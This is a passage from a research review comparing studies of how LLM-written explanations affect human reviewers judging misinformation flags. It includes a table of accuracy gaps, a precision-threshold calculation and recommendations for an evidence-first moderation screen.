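An explanation can reveal a verdict even if the screen doesn't display one. The 41 people whose two explanations agreed had very similar scores. Their published average and spread are consistent with 33 people judging seven of the eight claims correctly and the other eight people judging six correctly. Readers who thought independently would probably have varied more, so most of the 41 may simply have followed the explanations. A misinformation specialist on the research team had also reviewed the explanations in advance, which would not happen in a live queue.

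In the second experiment, 231 people judged claims about COVID-19 or politics and saw the two explanations one after the other. Accuracy was between 69% and 78% when the explanations agreed, and between 22% and 35% when they conflicted. People who saw no explanation had accuracies of 48% and 56%. Gong and colleagues did not include this group in their statistical tests, but its accuracy was well above that of people who saw conflicting explanations. Some participants said that the conflict made them think harder, but most judgments made after conflicting explanations were still wrong.

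Two other studies of readers show changes in attitude. In *Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 31 people rated climate posts before, during and after getting help from LLMs. On a scale from −5 to 5, their ratings of the posts' credibility fell from −1.2 to −2.3 with the help, and were −2.0 after it ended. But there was no comparison group, and every post had a misleading headline, so a person who became suspicious of everything would have seemed to improve. Liu and colleagues therefore decline to call the added scepticism better calibration. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which 291 readers preferred some explanation to none. But people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, as Palod and colleagues' ratings show.

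### Four reasons why the results conflict

The experiments that asked people to judge an AI's output, or a claim the AI had also judged, are easier to compare if we subtract the rate at which people accepted wrong verdicts from the rate at which they accepted right ones. The difference is zero for a person who accepts every verdict or guesses.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Gap in points |
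|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Same study: explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Same study: paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Same study: paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Same study: one-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation | 98% | 60% | 38 |
| Same study: paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 |
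| Warren and colleagues: evidence only | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| Same study: evidence and verdict explanation | 76% | 39% | 37 |

Some groups in Si and colleagues' study never saw the AI's verdict, so for them "accepted" means people reached the same answer as the AI. Tasks also differed in difficulty across studies, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

The effect of explanations on the gap seems to depend most on whether the evidence is on the same screen. Explanations widened the gap when people had no other information, as in the first comparison in Si and colleagues' study and in the study with exam problems. People who had only an explanation had a smaller gap than people who read the evidence instead. When Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence, adding an explanation did not change the gap.

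Seeing the evidence doesn't fully protect people from the AI's errors, though. When the AI was wrong, Si and colleagues' participants were right 54% of the time with the paragraphs alone, but only 43% of the time when they also had the explanation. This difference could be due to chance, but Jain and colleagues likewise found that people caught fewer errors when they saw an explanation and verdict as well as evidence. Warren and colleagues' result may therefore be partly due to their unusually clear documents.

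**The question reviewers are asked** probably matters too. In Si and colleagues' study, people who doubted an explanation still had to answer true or false, and without evidence they could only guess. Warren and colleagues let participants choose "Do more research", which required no proof that the AI was wrong. Participants avoided most of the wrong advice this way, but they also declined 24% to 29% of the right advice. On the invented platform, reviewers with verdict explanations who behaved like this would accept 304 right flags and 79 wrong ones, and send the remaining 217 for research that somebody would still have to do. No experiment covered here compared the two questions with everything else the same, so the size of the effect is unknown.

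**How often the AI is wrong** can reverse the result even if people behave in exactly the same way. In Si and colleagues' study, replacing paragraphs with an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. Explanations therefore lead to more correct decisions only if:

**share of flags that are right × 8 > share of flags that are wrong × 19**

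This is true when precision is above about 70%. The same calculation for Irons and colleagues' study gives a threshold of about 74%. Gabriel and colleagues used labels that were always right, which is the best possible case for explanations.

But when precision is high enough, a platform would do better to accept every flag without review. With Si and colleagues' figures, the threshold is about 73%, so reviewing with explanations is the best of the three options only between 70% and 73%. With Irons and colleagues' figures, the range is much wider, from 74% to about 95%. Both calculations assume that a wrong removal is no worse than a missed piece of misinformation, and that people don't become more trusting as the model improves. If they do, as the research on complacency suggests, explanations would be less useful at high precision than these ranges imply.

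**Whether the explanation argues one side** affects people in a fairly consistent direction. In both studies that compared two-sided explanations with one-sided ones, people given two-sided explanations accepted fewer wrong verdicts but also fewer right ones. Uncertainty explanations produced a similar but smaller pattern in Warren and colleagues' study, where none of the differences was significant. These formats seem mainly to make people more cautious, which could still be worthwhile on a platform where wrongly removing a post does more harm than leaving a false one up. But Jain and colleagues' debate format didn't improve accuracy, and in Gong and colleagues' second experiment, people did worse with conflicting explanations than with none.

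### What a reviewer's screen should show first

On this evidence, the screen should first show the post and a few short quotations from sources relevant to its claim. For the garlic post, it might show a sentence from a health agency about treating measles, along with the earliest dated copy of the photograph. The explanation, score and suggested category should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a first answer.

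Several details of the experiments suggest how to choose and present the quotations:

- **Keep them few, with a link to the whole source.** Irons and colleagues' three paragraphs saved time compared with the full article, while Si and colleagues' ten came to nearly 1,900 words per claim. For complicated claims, the reviewer may need the full document.
- **Name the source and give the date.** Without them, Warren and colleagues' participants looked for clues to reliability in the format and the statistics.
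- **Search for the claim, not for support for the flag.** If the software looks only for passages that match the model's conclusion, it may miss those that contradict it.
- **Let the reviewer search further.** In Si and colleagues' study, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of claims. GPT-3.5's verdicts were less accurate on those claims too, so its explanation couldn't reliably fill the gap.

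The reviewer should be able to uphold the flag, overturn it or ask for more research. The third option is especially important when the software finds no relevant evidence. Explanations helped people with the exam problems, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so an explanation may be less useful in such cases than it looks. If the platform has to show something, a two-sided explanation is probably safer than a one-sided one, as long as the reviewer can still decline to decide.

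A reviewer could give one answer before seeing the explanation and another after it, so the explanation could still point out something she had missed. The platform could then compare the two answers and count how often the explanation led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a correct decision.

The improvement from showing evidence first may be modest, as it was for Jain and colleagues' practised crowdworkers. Reading evidence also takes longer than reading an explanation, by about 30% in Irons and colleagues' study and 150% in Si and colleagues'. A platform that doesn't have time to do this for every flag could show evidence first only in categories where the model is often wrong. It could also randomly assign its own moderators to see either the evidence or the explanation first, and compare how well each group judges planted flags.
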